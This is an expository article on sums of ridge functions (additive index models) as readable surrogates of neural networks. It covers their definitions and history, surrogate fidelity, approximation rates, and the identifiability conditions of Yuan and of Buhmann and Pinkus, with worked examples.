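# Sums of ridge functions as readable approximations of complex learned functions

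## Ridge functions and sums of them

A ridge function is a function of several inputs that depends on them only through one weighted sum. For example, a formula that prices a house using only twice its floor area plus its garden area is a ridge function, even if the price rises and falls irregularly with that total. Mathematicians, tomographers and statisticians have all worked with sums of ridge functions. More recently, people have used these sums to try to understand neural networks, which pass their inputs through so many layers of weighted sums and simple curves that a person can't follow the calculation. Vaughan, Sudjianto and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Neural Networks based on Additive Index Models*, proposed a network that is itself a sum of ridge functions, and suggested that the same form could serve as a readable copy of other networks. Such a copy is useful only if it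 follows the original closely and a person can read it.

### One weighted sum, one curve

Pinkus, in *Ridge Functions*, defines a ridge function as any function of the form

f(x) = g(w·x),

where x is the list of inputs, w is a list of weights that are not all zero, and w·x is the weighted sum: multiply each input by its weight and add up the results. The list w is the direction of the ridge function. The one-variable curve g is its profile.

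With two inputs, the direction (2, 1) and the profile g(t) = t² give the function (2x₁ + x₂)². The weighted sum 2x₁ + x₂ equals 3 at (1, 1), (0, 3) and (2, −1), so the function equals 9 at all three points. They lie on the line 2x₁ + x₂ = 3, which is perpendicular to the direction (2, 1). The function is constant along every line perpendicular to that direction. Its graph is a long straight valley, and turning the profile upside down would make it a long straight ridge. With three inputs, the lines of constant value become planes, and with more inputs they become hyperplanes, the higher-dimensional equivalent.

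This constancy makes a ridge function easy to draw. A ridge function of fifty inputs needs only one curve, showing g(t) against t, and a bar chart of the fifty weights, whereas a general function of fifty inputs cannot be plotted as a surface. In the example above, the curve is a parabola and the two bars have heights 2 and 1. A reader can find a prediction by computing the weighted sum, locating it on the horizontal axis of the curve and reading off the height.

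The overall size of the bars has no meaning, because the direction (4, 2) with the profile t²/4 gives exactly the same function as before. Statisticians usually remove this ambiguity by requiring each direction to have length 1. The bars can be compared with one another only if the inputs share a common scale. For example, switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the weight on temperature.

*Projection Pursuit Regression* (Friedman and Stuetzle, 1980) modelled air pollution in San Jose from 213 observations of wind speed, temperature, sunshine and the wind direction at two times of day, with all the inputs put on a common scale. The first ridge function it found had a weight of 0.83 on wind speed, −0.55 on temperature, 0.10 on the afternoon wind direction and zero on the other two inputs. Reversing every weight and mirroring the curve leaves the function unchanged, so the paper interpreted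 this combination as "temperature minus wind speed". Pollution stayed roughly constant while this quantity was low and rose steeply, along a nearly straight line, once it was high, which means that hot, still days were the most polluted. This ridge function is very easy to interpret, partly because only two of its five weights were large.

### The additive index model

One ridge function can vary in one direction only, which is too little for most purposes. The remedy is to add several:

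f(x) = g₁(w₁·x) + g₂(w₂·x) + … + g_K(w_K·x).

Each of the K terms has its own direction and profile, and the fitting procedure has to find both. Statisticians call such a sum an additive index model and its directions "projection indices". They often use "ridge function" for the profile g alone, whereas mathematicians such as Pinkus use it for the whole function of many inputs.

Multiplication shows what the sum adds. The product x₁x₂ does not look like a sum of curves at all, but Friedman and Stuetzle pointed out that

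x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

The product x₁x₂ equals (x₁ + x₂)²/4 − (x₁ − x₂)²/4, which is a sum of two ridge functions with directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) and parabolas as profiles. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, the first term is 25/4 and the second is 1/4, so the difference is 6, the product of 3 and 2. A sum of ridge functions can therefore express an interaction, in which the effect of one input depends on the value of another.

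When the outcome is a probability or a count, the sum usually passes through one further curve that keeps the prediction in the permitted range. Peng, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Efficient First-Order Methods for Estimating Generalized Additive Index Models*, write this as

h(E[y | x]) = g₁(w₁·x) + … + g_K(w_K·x),

where E[y | x] is the average outcome for inputs x and h is a link function that the analyst picks in advance. For a yes-or-no outcome h is commonly the log-odds, so that the ridge functions add up to the log-odds of a "yes". Peng and colleagues also note that analysts typically choose a small K, often smaller than the number of inputs.

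People hope this form is readable because each term is defined by one curve and one list of weights, and a person can look at both directly. Since the terms only add, a reader can study them one at a time and then sum their contributions.

### Where the name comes from

Pinkus notes that mathematicians studied ridge functions as "plane waves" long before the functions got their current name. A vibrating string illustrates the older name. If F(x, t) is the displacement of the string at position x and time t, the general solution of the wave equation is F(x, t) = f₁(x − ct) + f₂(x + ct), where f₁ gives a shape travelling right at speed c and f₂ gives one travelling left at the same speed. Each term is a ridge function of position and time. Pinkus shows that, for a whole family of such equations in two variables, the solutions are sums of ridge functions whose directions are determined by the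 equation and whose profiles are almost arbitrary.

The name "ridge function" dates from Logan and Shepp (1975), *Optimal reconstruction of a function from its projections*. The paper concerns X-ray tomography, where a scanner measures the total density of an object along many parallel lines, then turns and measures again. A finite number of views never determines the density completely, so reconstruction requires a rule for choosing among the images that fit. Logan and Shepp chose the image with the least variation about its mean. They proved that this image is unique and is a sum of ridge functions, one for each view. It also approximates the true density with the least squared error of any sum of ridge functions in those directions. Sums of ridge functions were thus used from the start to approximate complicated functions, though the scanner set the directions and nobody had to search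 for them.

A few years later, Friedman and Stuetzle applied sums of ridge functions to regression, the statistical task of predicting an outcome from inputs. Their procedure, projection pursuit regression, adds ridge functions one at a time and searches for the direction of each.

Ridge regression fits an ordinary linear model while penalising large weights. It is unrelated to ridge functions and involves no profiles or sum of curves. The two are easy to confuse in a library search because the journal version, *Projection Pursuit Regression* (1981), appeared in the same issue of the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* as an article applying ridge regression to marketing.

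### Related models

Several common models are special cases of the additive index model or closely related to it. In the table, N is the number of inputs and b is a constant.

| Model | Formula | What the data determine | What one can draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | b + w·x | one list of weights | one bar chart |
| Single-index model (K = 1) | g(w·x) | one direction, one profile | one curve and one bar chart |
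| Generalized additive model | g₁(x₁) + … + g_N(x_N) | one curve per raw input | N curves, no weights needed |
| Model with pairwise interactions | the same, plus terms g_ij(x_i, x_j) | curves, and surfaces for pairs | N curves and a heat map per pair |
| Additive index model | g₁(w₁·x) + … + g_K(w_K·x) | K directions, K profiles | K curves and K bar charts |
| Multi-index model | G(w₁·x, …, w_r·x) | r directions, one function of r variables | a surface if r = 2; nothing so direct if r is larger |
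| One-hidden-layer network | a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_Kσ(w_K·x + b_K) | directions, shifts b_k and multipliers a_k | K copies of one curve, shifted and rescaled |

The generalized additive model, the main rival, is an additive index model in which each direction has a single non-zero weight, so each curve depends on one raw input. In *Neural Additive Models*, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues fit each curve with a small neural network. A doctor can see how such a model uses a patient's age by looking at the age curve alone. But the model has no interactions. The effect of changing x₁ is the same whatever the value of x₂, so the model cannot represent even the product x₁x₂.

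Free directions lift that restriction, but once age enters several weighted sums together with other inputs, no single plot shows its contribution. Phan, Clayton and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this drawback in *Projected Neural Additive Models as Universal Approximators*, which presents their version of the additive index model, the projected neural additive model (PNAM). Vaughan and colleagues' explainable neural network (xNN) has the same form and the same drawback. In both designs, each profile is learned by a subnetwork, a small network with one input and one output.

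Pairwise terms can also represent interactions, and each term is still a function of raw inputs. But N inputs have N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten inputs and 1,225 for fifty, and a model that has only pairwise terms cannot represent the three-way product x₁x₂x₃. Phan and colleagues sensibly suggest that the pairwise model is easier to read if a few low-order interactions of raw inputs dominate, and that learned directions do better when the interactions involve many inputs or when nobody knows beforehand which inputs interact.

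The multi-index model is the most general form that uses only a few weighted sums. Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, define it as a function that depends on the inputs only through a linear transformation of them, usually to far fewer dimensions. The transformation produces r weighted sums, which a function G combines. An additive index model with few terms is the special case where G is a sum of curves, one for each weighted sum. In general G may combine the weighted sums in any way, so a reader who knows the directions knows which weighted sums matter but not how the output depends on them. Bruna and Hsu call G the "link function", a term that means something different in Peng and colleagues' formula.

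The last row of the table connects ridge functions to neural networks. In a network with one hidden layer, each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a shift and applies a fixed curve σ, the activation function. Each unit therefore computes a ridge function, as Pinkus observes, and the whole network is a sum of them. This sum can still be hard to read, because the network cannot adapt the shape of σ and may need hundreds of units where an additive index model needs a handful of terms. If twenty units share a direction, their shifted copies of σ add up to a single profile, so one plot can replace twenty. An additive index model fits a single profile for each direction from the start.

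### Learned functions, surrogates and fidelity

A learned function is the rule a trained model uses to turn inputs into predictions. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to fit a set of examples. Anyone with access to the model can evaluate the function at any input, but the function is hard to understand when it depends on millions of these numbers, which is what people usually mean when they call a model a "black box".

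Vaughan and colleagues describe two ways to use sums of ridge functions as readable models. The first is to train the sum on the data and use it to make the predictions, so that its curves and weights are the model. Agarwal and colleagues make this claim for their additive networks, whose plots they call "an exact description" of how the model computes a prediction. The second is to keep the black box and build a surrogate by fitting the sum to the black box's outputs instead of the real outcomes. The curves and weights then describe the surrogate exactly, but they describe the black box only as far as the two models agree.

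Fidelity measures that agreement. A common version, which *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) applies to surrogates of a model's behaviour near a single input, is the share of the variance in the black box's predictions that the surrogate reproduces:

fidelity = 1 − Σ(black box − surrogate)² / Σ(black box − its mean)².

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, which some methods require. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) uses "faithful" only for surrogates that must match the original at every input of interest. A fitted sum of curves will normally not meet that standard.

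A surrogate with high fidelity can also predict poorly. Suppose that a black box predicts 2, 4, 6 and 8 for four cases and that its surrogate predicts 2, 5, 5 and 8. The squared differences add up to 2, against a total variation of 20, so the fidelity is 0.90. If the real outcomes are 3, 3, 7 and 7, the black box accounts for 75% of their variation and the surrogate for only 37.5%. The surrogate missed only a small part of the black box's variation, but that part contributed much of the black box's accuracy. These invented cases are not evidence about practice, but *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports the same pattern in regression experiments, where linear surrogates tracked a network's outputs closely and still predicted worse than the network, and sometimes worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

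*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) argues that someone who reads an additive summary of a black box loses the same information as someone who fits an additive model from scratch, even though the black box still uses interactions to predict. Suppose that the inputs are statistically independent, and for each input draw the black box's average prediction as that input varies. The sum of those curves is the best additive summary of the model in mean squared error, and it omits exactly the share of the model's variance that comes from interactions. That share can be all of the variance, as when the black box computes x₁x₂ and both inputs average zero. Each curve is then a flat line at zero, whereas the two parabolas of Friedman and Stuetzle reproduce the function exactly.

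## Which functions a sum of ridge functions can represent, and how many terms it takes

A sum of two ridge functions can represent the product x₁x₂, which no generalized additive model can. With enough terms, such sums can approximate any continuous function, but the number of terms needed can grow very quickly with the number of inputs.

### Products and quadratic functions

The product of three inputs takes four cubes:

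x₁x₂x₃ = (1/24)[(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)³ − (x₁ + x₂ − x₃)³ − (x₁ − x₂ + x₃)³ + (x₁ − x₂ − x₃)³].

At (3, 2, 1), the bracket is 216 − 64 − 8 + 0 = 144, and 144/24 = 6, which equals 3 · 2 · 1. The expansion of each cube contains ±6x₁x₂x₃, with the same sign as the cube has in the bracket, so these four terms add up to 24x₁x₂x₃ and all the others cancel.

Phan and colleagues use the general version, the polarization identity, which writes a product of d inputs as a combination of 2^(d−1) powers. Four inputs take eight terms and ten inputs take 512, which is too many curves and bar charts for anyone to read. But if the inputs are positive, the product of ten is exp(log x₁ + … + log x₁₀), a single ridge function of the logarithms. The number of terms can therefore depend heavily on the scale on which the analyst enters the inputs. Division, which Phan and colleagues list among the operations that their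 model cannot approximate compactly, also becomes a single ridge function on a logarithmic scale, since x₁/x₂ = exp(log x₁ − log x₂).

Quadratic functions are much cheaper than long products. A quadratic form is a sum of squares and pairwise products with any coefficients. One can write it as xᵀAx, where the symmetric matrix A holds the coefficient of each square on its diagonal and half the coefficient of each product in the two matching places off the diagonal. The eigendecomposition of A, a standard calculation in linear algebra, finds N perpendicular directions v₁, …, v_N and N numbers λ₁, …, λ_N such that

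xᵀAx = λ₁(v₁·x)² + … + λ_N(v_N·x)².

So a quadratic form in N inputs needs at most N parabolas, and fewer if some of the λ's are zero. For x₁x₂, the λ's are ½ and −½, and the formula gives back the two parabolas with directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). With ten inputs, ten squares can replace up to 45 pairwise terms.

The shortest sum isn't always the most readable one. Take the sum of all 45 products of two different inputs among ten. The eigendecomposition gives one direction with equal weights and nine more that mix the inputs with both signs. But the same function is also

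½(x₁ + … + x₁₀)² − ½x₁² − … − ½x₁₀².

This has eleven terms instead of ten, but a reader would surely prefer it because ten of them are plain curves in one raw input each and the other depends on the total.

### Any continuous function, given enough terms

The polarization identity also covers repeated factors, since x₁²x₂ is the product of x₁, x₁ and x₂. Every polynomial is therefore a finite sum of ridge functions. By Weierstrass's theorem, polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region as closely as one likes, so sums of ridge functions can too. Diaconis and Shahshahani (1984) worked out this theory for projection pursuit in *On Nonlinear Functions of Linear Combinations*.

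Phan and colleagues extend the argument to subnetworks. To get within ε of a continuous function, they first choose a polynomial within ε/2 of it and write that polynomial as a sum of K ridge functions. A small network with one input can approximate any continuous curve on a bounded interval, so each subnetwork can approximate its profile to within ε/(2K). These K errors add up to less than ε/2, so the total error stays below ε.

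Phan and colleagues describe this as the first theoretical foundation for the PNAM. That is fair for the architecture, but the underlying fact about ridge functions is much older. Pinkus (1997), in *Approximating By Ridge Functions*, already thought it was fairly well understood what such sums can approximate. He thought much less was known about how good the approximation is for a given number of terms and how to find it.

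The theorem does not limit the number of terms. *Best Approximation by Ridge Functions in Lp-Spaces* (Maiorov, 2010) cites a result of Lin and Pinkus that no fixed number is enough. For any K, there is a continuous function that sums of K ridge functions cannot approximate arbitrarily closely, even when the directions and profiles are chosen freely.

A general polynomial of degree 4 in ten inputs has 1,001 coefficients, while a ridge function whose profile has degree 4 has only 15 adjustable numbers, namely ten weights and five coefficients. Phan and colleagues conclude from this kind of count that some polynomials need at least 1,001/15 terms, or 67 after rounding up. An argument in Pinkus's survey shows that 715 terms always suffice, which is the number of distinct products of exactly four factors from ten inputs. Almost any 715 directions work for every polynomial of this degree, and only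 the profiles have to change. Phan and colleagues also construct the directions explicitly, one input at a time, but for this case their construction allows for 5⁹ terms, nearly two million.

### A test for exact equality

For two inputs, a calculation with derivatives settles whether a function is exactly a sum of ridge functions in given directions. The ridge function g(ax + by) is constant along lines perpendicular to (a, b). Its derivative along those lines is therefore zero, so the operator b∂/∂x − a∂/∂y removes it. Applying one such operator for each direction removes every term of a sum, whatever the order. Diaconis and Shahshahani showed that the converse holds as well. In the form that Pinkus gives, f(x, y) is a sum of ridge functions with the directions (a₁, b₁), …, (a_K, b_K), no two of them parallel, if and only if

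(b₁∂/∂x − a₁∂/∂y) … (b_K∂/∂x − a_K∂/∂y) f = 0.

Take f = xy with the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). The first operator, ∂/∂x − ∂/∂y, turns xy into y − x. The second, −∂/∂x − ∂/∂y, turns y − x into 1 − 1 = 0, so f passes the test. With the raw directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the operators are −∂/∂y and ∂/∂x. They turn xy into −x and then into −1, so f fails, as expected. It also passes with other pairs of directions, such as (1, ¼) and (1, −¼), so the directions are not unique even in this small example.

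The function exp(xy) fails for every finite number of directions. The first operator turns it into (b₁y − a₁x)exp(xy). Each further operator multiplies the leading part of the polynomial in front by another factor of the same kind and adds only terms of lower degree. After K operators, exp(xy) stands multiplied by a polynomial whose leading part is

(b₁y − a₁x)(b₂y − a₂x) … (b_Ky − a_Kx).

None of these factors is zero everywhere, so neither is the result. No choice of directions helps, and no finite K is large enough.

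This failure matters very little to someone who only wants a good approximation. Take the series exp(xy) = 1 + xy + (xy)²/2 + …, with x and y both between −1 and 1. The approximation 1 + xy takes two ridge functions and has an error of up to 0.72. Keeping the terms through the fourth power of xy gives a polynomial of degree 8. Phan and colleagues prove in a lemma that a polynomial of degree P in two inputs needs at most P + 1 directions, so nine ridge functions are enough to keep the error to at most 0.01 everywhere on the square.

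Pinkus notes that this test does not extend to three or more inputs. A ridge function of three inputs is constant along planes, so each direction no longer corresponds to a single derivative. For the general case, he cites a criterion from his work with Lin.

### How fast the error falls

Smoothness determines the general rate. Suppose that a function of N inputs has s continuous derivatives on a closed and bounded region. Phan and colleagues prove that some sum of K ridge functions has a largest error of at most

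C · K^(−s/(N−1)),

where C depends on the region, on N and s, and on the size of the function and its derivatives, but not on K.

The proof starts from Jackson's theorem, which provides a polynomial of degree P whose error is at most a constant times P^(−s). That polynomial can be written as a sum of at most (P + 1)^(N−1) ridge functions. K terms therefore allow a degree of about K^(1/(N−1)), and substituting this for P in Jackson's bound gives an error of at most a constant times K^(−s/(N−1)). Pinkus had derived the same rate in 1997 by essentially the same argument, though with a less explicit choice of directions.

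With ten inputs and two derivatives, the bound falls as K^(−2/9). Halving it takes 2^(9/2) times as many terms, or about 23 times as many. A model that starts with ten terms would need about 226 to halve the bound and about 5,100 to quarter it. The general factor is 2^((N−1)/s):

| Number of inputs | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 512 | 23 | 4.8 |
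| 50 | 560 trillion | 24 million | 4,900 |

Each entry is the factor by which the number of terms must grow to halve the error bound. This factor is small for two inputs but impractically large for fifty, unless the function is extremely smooth or has some other structure that helps.

Maiorov proves that, in general, no choice of directions and profiles can do better than this bound. His result concerns Sobolev classes, which are sets of functions with a common limit on the size of their derivatives up to order s. He shows that for every K, such a class contains a function whose distance from every sum of K ridge functions is at least a constant times K^(−s/(N−1)).

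Maiorov's proof uses functions made of many small bumps on a grid, each pointing up or down. A bump of width h can be only about h^s high, or its derivatives would be too large. The directions of m bumps can form 2^m patterns. A profile is an arbitrary curve and could contain unlimited detail, so he first reduces the problem to polynomials of limited degree, where each profile has a limited number of coefficients. He then counts the patterns that sums of K ridge functions can match. Once m is a suitable multiple of K^(N/(N−1)), they can match at most 2^(m/4) of the 2^m patterns. Some pattern therefore differs from all of these in so many places that every sum of K ridge functions is wrong on a fixed fraction of its bumps. With that many bumps, each is about K^(−1/(N−1)) wide, so its height, and with it the error, is about K^(−s/(N−1)).

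Maiorov's theorem covers a range of ways to measure the error. For the largest error, the measure in Phan and colleagues' theorem, *On the best approximation by ridge functions in the uniform norm* (2002) had already established the same order. *On the Approximation of Functional Classes Equipped with a Uniform Measure* (1999) finds the same rate for all but a small fraction of functions drawn at random from a smoothness class, so the difficult functions are not rare. But the functions in real prediction problems are not drawn uniformly from a Sobolev class, so this result does not settle how difficult those problems are.

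These rates can overstate the advantage of ridge functions when comparing models. Polynomials with K coefficients have a worst-case error of order K^(−s/N), so ridge functions improve the exponent only from s/N to s/(N − 1), the equivalent of removing one input. Each ridge function also contains a whole curve with its own parameters. Phan and colleagues count these as well and find that the PNAM needs about ε^(−N/s) parameters to reach an error of ε. Standard multi-layer networks need about as many for functions known only to be smooth. Adding up separate curves therefore requires no extra parameters by this measure, although the number of curves a person would have to read may still be enormous.

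### Why a few terms may still be enough

These theorems assume only that a function is smooth. Pinkus doubted that smoothness classes were the right ones to study for ridge functions, and his doubt seems justified. If a sum of five or ten terms works well on a problem with many inputs, the function must have some structure beyond smoothness.

A function is easier to approximate if it is an average of ridge functions, possibly infinitely many, each with a root-mean-square size of at most c. Averaging K of them drawn at random then gives a typical error of at most a constant times c/√K. The number of inputs does not appear in this bound, and halving the error takes four times as many terms. Pinkus attributes the result to Maurey and, independently, to Jones. People often call sets of such functions "Barron-type" classes, after the statistician Andrew Barron, who described one of them by the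 frequencies that a function contains.

The bell-shaped function exp(−(x₁² + … + x_N²)/2) has this property. It is the average of cos(w·x) when each weight in w comes from a standard normal distribution, and each cosine is a ridge function. The average of a hundred randomly drawn cosines has a typical error of at most 0.1, whether there are 2 inputs or 200. But if all 200 inputs vary by about 1, the bell-shaped function is practically zero almost everywhere, so the constant zero approximates it better than the hundred cosines do. Pinkus warned that bounds of this type do not escape the problem of many inputs. He argued that the difficulty has merely been "transferred to the class of functions being approximated", which seems to become more restricted as the number of inputs grows. A hundred cosines with random weights on every input would also be of no use to a reader.

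A more promising case is the multi-index form, f(x) = G(w₁·x, …, w_r·x), in which f depends on only r weighted sums of its inputs, with r much smaller than N. A weighted sum of these sums is itself a weighted sum of the inputs, so any ridge function of the r sums is also a ridge function of x. Phan and colleagues' theorem therefore applies to G with r in place of N, and the error bound falls as K^(−s/(r−1)). For a function of ten inputs that has two derivatives and depends on three weighted sums, halving the bound takes twice as many terms, compared with about 23 times as many without that structure.

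We can generally expect some reduction of this kind in physical laws because a law of nature cannot depend on whether people measure in feet or metres. *Data-driven dimensional analysis* (Constantine, del Rosario and Iaccarino, 2017) starts from this principle, which the Buckingham Pi theorem makes precise. If m input quantities have units built from b independent base units, such as metres, seconds and kilograms, then the law relates a dimensionless version of the output to m − b dimensionless groups, each a product of powers of the inputs. The logarithm of such a product is a weighted sum of the inputs' logarithms, so each group corresponds to one direction in the log-inputs. One further direction restores the units of the output, giving m − b + 1 weighted sums in all.

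The drag on a sphere in a steady flow shows how this works. The force F depends on the fluid's density ρ, its viscosity μ, the speed v and the diameter d, so m = 4. There are three base units, which leaves one dimensionless group. This is the Reynolds number ρvd/μ, and the law has the form F = ρv²d² · φ(ρvd/μ) for some curve φ. Taking logarithms gives

log F = (log ρ + 2 log v + 2 log d) + ψ(log ρ + log v + log d − log μ),

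where ψ is the logarithm of φ, written as a function of the logarithm of the Reynolds number. This is exactly a sum of two ridge functions of the four log-inputs, one with a straight line as its profile and one with a curve that experiments have to supply.

The sum appears here only because a single group is left and the formula predicts log F instead of F. With several groups, dimensional analysis identifies which weighted sums matter but not how they combine. Constantine and colleagues use two groups for turbulent pipe flow, and the effects of these groups need not add up even after taking logarithms. In the paper's claim that "all empirical models are ridge functions", a ridge function is any function of a few weighted sums, which is a broader meaning than the one used here.

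The reduction is also smaller than one might expect from that claim. Dimensional analysis reduces the number of weighted sums from m to m − b + 1, and the international system has seven base units, so it can remove at most six. Going from four sums to two, as with the sphere, helps a great deal, but going from fifty to forty-four does not. An input that is already a pure number, such as an angle or a count, adds a dimensionless group of its own, so it does not contribute to the reduction. Constantine and colleagues limit the argument to physical systems and note that fields such as the social sciences may have no such laws.

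Without guidance from theory, one can measure r, the number of weighted sums a function depends on. Constantine and colleagues take the gradient, the list of the function's rates of change in each input, at many points. They multiply each gradient by its own transpose to get an N-by-N matrix and average these matrices over the points. Each eigenvalue of the average is the mean squared rate of change along the corresponding eigenvector. An eigenvalue of zero means the function does not change in that direction, so r is the number of non-zero eigenvalues. A small r makes a short sum more likely, but it does not guarantee an exact one. The calculation gives r = 2 both for x₁x₂, which is a sum of two ridge functions, and for exp(x₁x₂), which is not a finite sum of ridge functions.

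## When two different sums describe the same function

The product x₁x₂ equals ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)² and also 25(x₁ + 0.01x₂)² − 25(x₁ − 0.01x₂)². The first sum uses two gentle parabolas that weight both inputs equally. In the second, two steep parabolas depend almost entirely on x₁ and nearly cancel, so a reader could easily conclude from bar charts of the weights that x₂ hardly matters. Both sums give the same prediction for every input, so data cannot distinguish them, and neither set of curves and weights can count as the structure of the function.

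A model is identifiable if only one set of directions and profiles yields a given function, apart from trivial changes. These include reordering the terms, rescaling a direction and stretching its profile to match, and adding a constant to one profile while subtracting it from another. Simple conventions rule out most of these changes. Chen and Samworth, in *Generalized additive and index models with shape constraints*, make every profile zero at zero and put the leftover constant in a separate intercept. They also scale each direction so that its absolute weights add up to 1, and choose its sign so that the first non-zero weight is positive. These conventions don't reduce the two sums for x₁x₂ to one, because their directions differ by more than scaling.

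### Exchanging lines and parabolas

Straight lines are the easiest profiles to rewrite. The function 3x₁ + x₂ is a single ridge function, but it also equals 2(x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂), and any other pair of non-parallel directions would work too. A line can also move into a curved profile:

x₁² + x₂ = (x₁² − 3x₁) + (3x₁ + x₂).

The parabola has its lowest point at x₁ = 0 on the left and at x₁ = 1.5 on the right, where the second term offsets this shift. Someone who looked only at the parabola would draw a different conclusion about x₁ in each case.

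Parabolas can replace one another even without any lines:

x₁² + x₂² = ½[(x₁ + x₂)² + (x₁ − x₂)²].

At (3, 1), both sides equal 10. The function's graph is a round bowl, so any two perpendicular directions describe it equally well.

The product has even more freedom. For any non-zero a and b,

x₁x₂ = c(ax₁ + bx₂)² − c(ax₁ − bx₂)², with c = 1/(4ab).

Expanding the right side cancels the squares of x₁ and x₂ and leaves 4abc · x₁x₂, which equals x₁x₂. With a = 2 and b = 1, the multiplier c is ⅛, and at (3, 2) the formula gives (64 − 16)/8 = 6. The bars for x₁ and x₂ can have any relative heights, because those heights depend only on the choice of a and b.

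### Yuan's conditions

Statisticians had long left open whether any useful restrictions would make the additive index model identifiable. Yuan (2011), in *On the Identifiability of Additive Index Models*, answered that some do. In full, the conditions are:

- At most one profile is a straight line, and its direction is perpendicular to all the others.
- At most one profile is quadratic.
- The directions are linearly independent, meaning that no direction is a weighted sum of the others.

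Of the two sums for x₁² + x₂, only the one on the left meets the condition on lines. Its line has direction (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the parabola's direction (1, 0), while the line in the other sum has direction (3, 1), which is not.

A short calculation with two inputs shows why parabolas need a condition of their own and other curves do not. Suppose that

g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) = h₁(s) + h₂(t),

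where s = p₁x₁ + q₁x₂ and t = p₂x₁ + q₂x₂ have non-parallel directions and all the profiles are smooth. Differentiate both sides once in x₁ and once in x₂. The left side becomes zero, so

p₁q₁h₁″(s) + p₂q₂h₂″(t) = 0.

Since s and t can vary independently, both terms must be constant. If s mixes the two inputs, p₁q₁ is not zero, so h₁″ is constant and h₁ is a parabola or a line. If h₁ has any other shape, its direction must be one of the raw inputs. The same argument works for any two non-parallel directions, because their weighted sums can serve as new inputs.

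Linear independence limits the number of terms to the number of inputs. Without that limit, uniqueness can fail for cubes as well:

x₁³ = (1/6)[4(x₁ + x₂)³ + 4(x₁ − x₂)³ − (x₁ + 2x₂)³ − (x₁ − 2x₂)³].

At (1, 1), the bracket is 32 + 0 − 27 + 1 = 6, so the formula gives 1. Every term on the right depends on x₂, although the function does not. This doesn't contradict Yuan's theorem, which, as Chen and Samworth state it, compares only sums that both meet its conditions. The longer sum doesn't meet them, because four directions in two inputs cannot be linearly independent. A fitting procedure that can add terms could still arrive at the longer sum.

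A single ridge function is much simpler because its slopes give its direction. The slopes of (2x₁ + x₂)² in x₁ and x₂ are 4(2x₁ + x₂) and 2(2x₁ + x₂), so their ratio is 2 to 1 wherever they are not zero. Lin and Kulasekera (2007), in *Identifiability of single-index models and additive-index models*, proved identifiability for one ridge function without relying on slopes, assuming only that the function is continuous, and then extended the discussion to sums.

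Yuan's guarantee does not cover x₁x₂, because the product needs two quadratic profiles. This gap is serious because expressing interactions is the main advantage of free directions over a generalized additive model. However, Yuan also shows that when several profiles are quadratic, the remaining profiles and their directions are still identifiable. In x₁x₂ + sin(x₃ + x₄), for instance, the sine, its direction, and the sum of the two parabolas, x₁x₂, are all unique, but the individual parabolas are arbitrary. A reader would probably do better to look at that sum, as a small table of coefficients for squares and products, than at the separate parabolas.

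Yuan suggests using the theorem to check whether a plain additive model is enough. If the true function is a sum of curves in the raw inputs and meets the theorem's conditions, any other sum describing the same function that also meets them must have the same raw inputs as its directions.

### Perpendicular directions

One way to extend uniqueness to the product is to allow only perpendicular directions of length 1. Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto (2019), in *Enhancing Explainability of Neural Networks through Architecture Constraints*, build this requirement into the training of an xNN and prove that weaker conditions then guarantee uniqueness. At most one profile may still be a straight line, but several may be quadratic as long as the coefficients of their squared terms all differ.

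The proof works because a sum of parabolas along perpendicular directions of length 1 is the eigendecomposition of its quadratic form, with the directions as eigenvectors and the coefficients of the squares as eigenvalues. The function determines the matrix of the quadratic form, and the unit eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix are unique up to sign when their eigenvalues differ.

The coefficients for x₁x₂ are ½ and −½. Because they differ, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are the only perpendicular directions that let us write the product as a sum of two parabolas. For x₁² + x₂², the coefficients are both 1, so any two perpendicular directions work.

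Almost equal coefficients are nearly as bad in practice as equal ones. The function x₁² + 1.01x₂² has a unique form in theory, but 0.5025[(x₁ + x₂)² + (x₁ − x₂)²] differs from it by at most 0.005 when both inputs lie between −1 and 1, which is too small a difference to detect in most real datasets.

The unique form also depends on the units of the inputs. Suppose x₁ is a length in metres and an analyst switches to centimetres, u = 100x₁. The perpendicular form now uses u + x₂ and u − x₂, which are 100x₁ + x₂ and 100x₁ − x₂ in the old units. For any positive a and b, the directions (a, b) and (a, −b) become perpendicular in suitable units. Putting all inputs on a common scale makes the result reproducible, but the form is still a convention rather than a fact about the function.

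### Fixed directions and polynomial differences

Suppose two sums describe the same function using the same K directions, no two of them parallel, and continuous profiles. Buhmann and Pinkus (1999) prove in *Identifying Linear Combinations of Ridge Functions* that the two profiles for each direction can differ only by a polynomial of degree at most K − 2.

For smooth profiles, the proof is an argument from Diaconis and Shahshahani. Subtract one analyst's sum from the other's, and let d₁, …, d_K be the differences between their profiles. Then

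d₁(w₁·x) + … + d_K(w_K·x) = 0.

To isolate d₁, we remove the other terms one at a time with directional derivatives, as in the test for exact equality. For each term, we differentiate along a vector that is perpendicular to that term's direction but not to w₁. Such a vector exists because the two directions are not parallel. After K − 1 steps, only a non-zero constant times the (K − 1)-th derivative of d₁ is left, and it must be zero everywhere. So d₁ is a polynomial of degree at most K − 2, and the same reasoning applies to every other profile.

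Buhmann and Pinkus extend the result to continuous profiles by first smoothing them slightly. The only exceptions are functions too discontinuous to draw, which satisfy g(x + y) = g(x) + g(y) without being straight lines.

With two fixed directions, the theorem leaves only constants to choose. Once someone has settled on (1, 1) and (1, −1), the parabolas for x₁x₂ follow. With the four directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1), quadratic differences are possible:

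2x₁² + 2x₂² − (x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)² = 0.

Adding any multiple of this line to a sum with those directions changes all four curves and none of the predictions.

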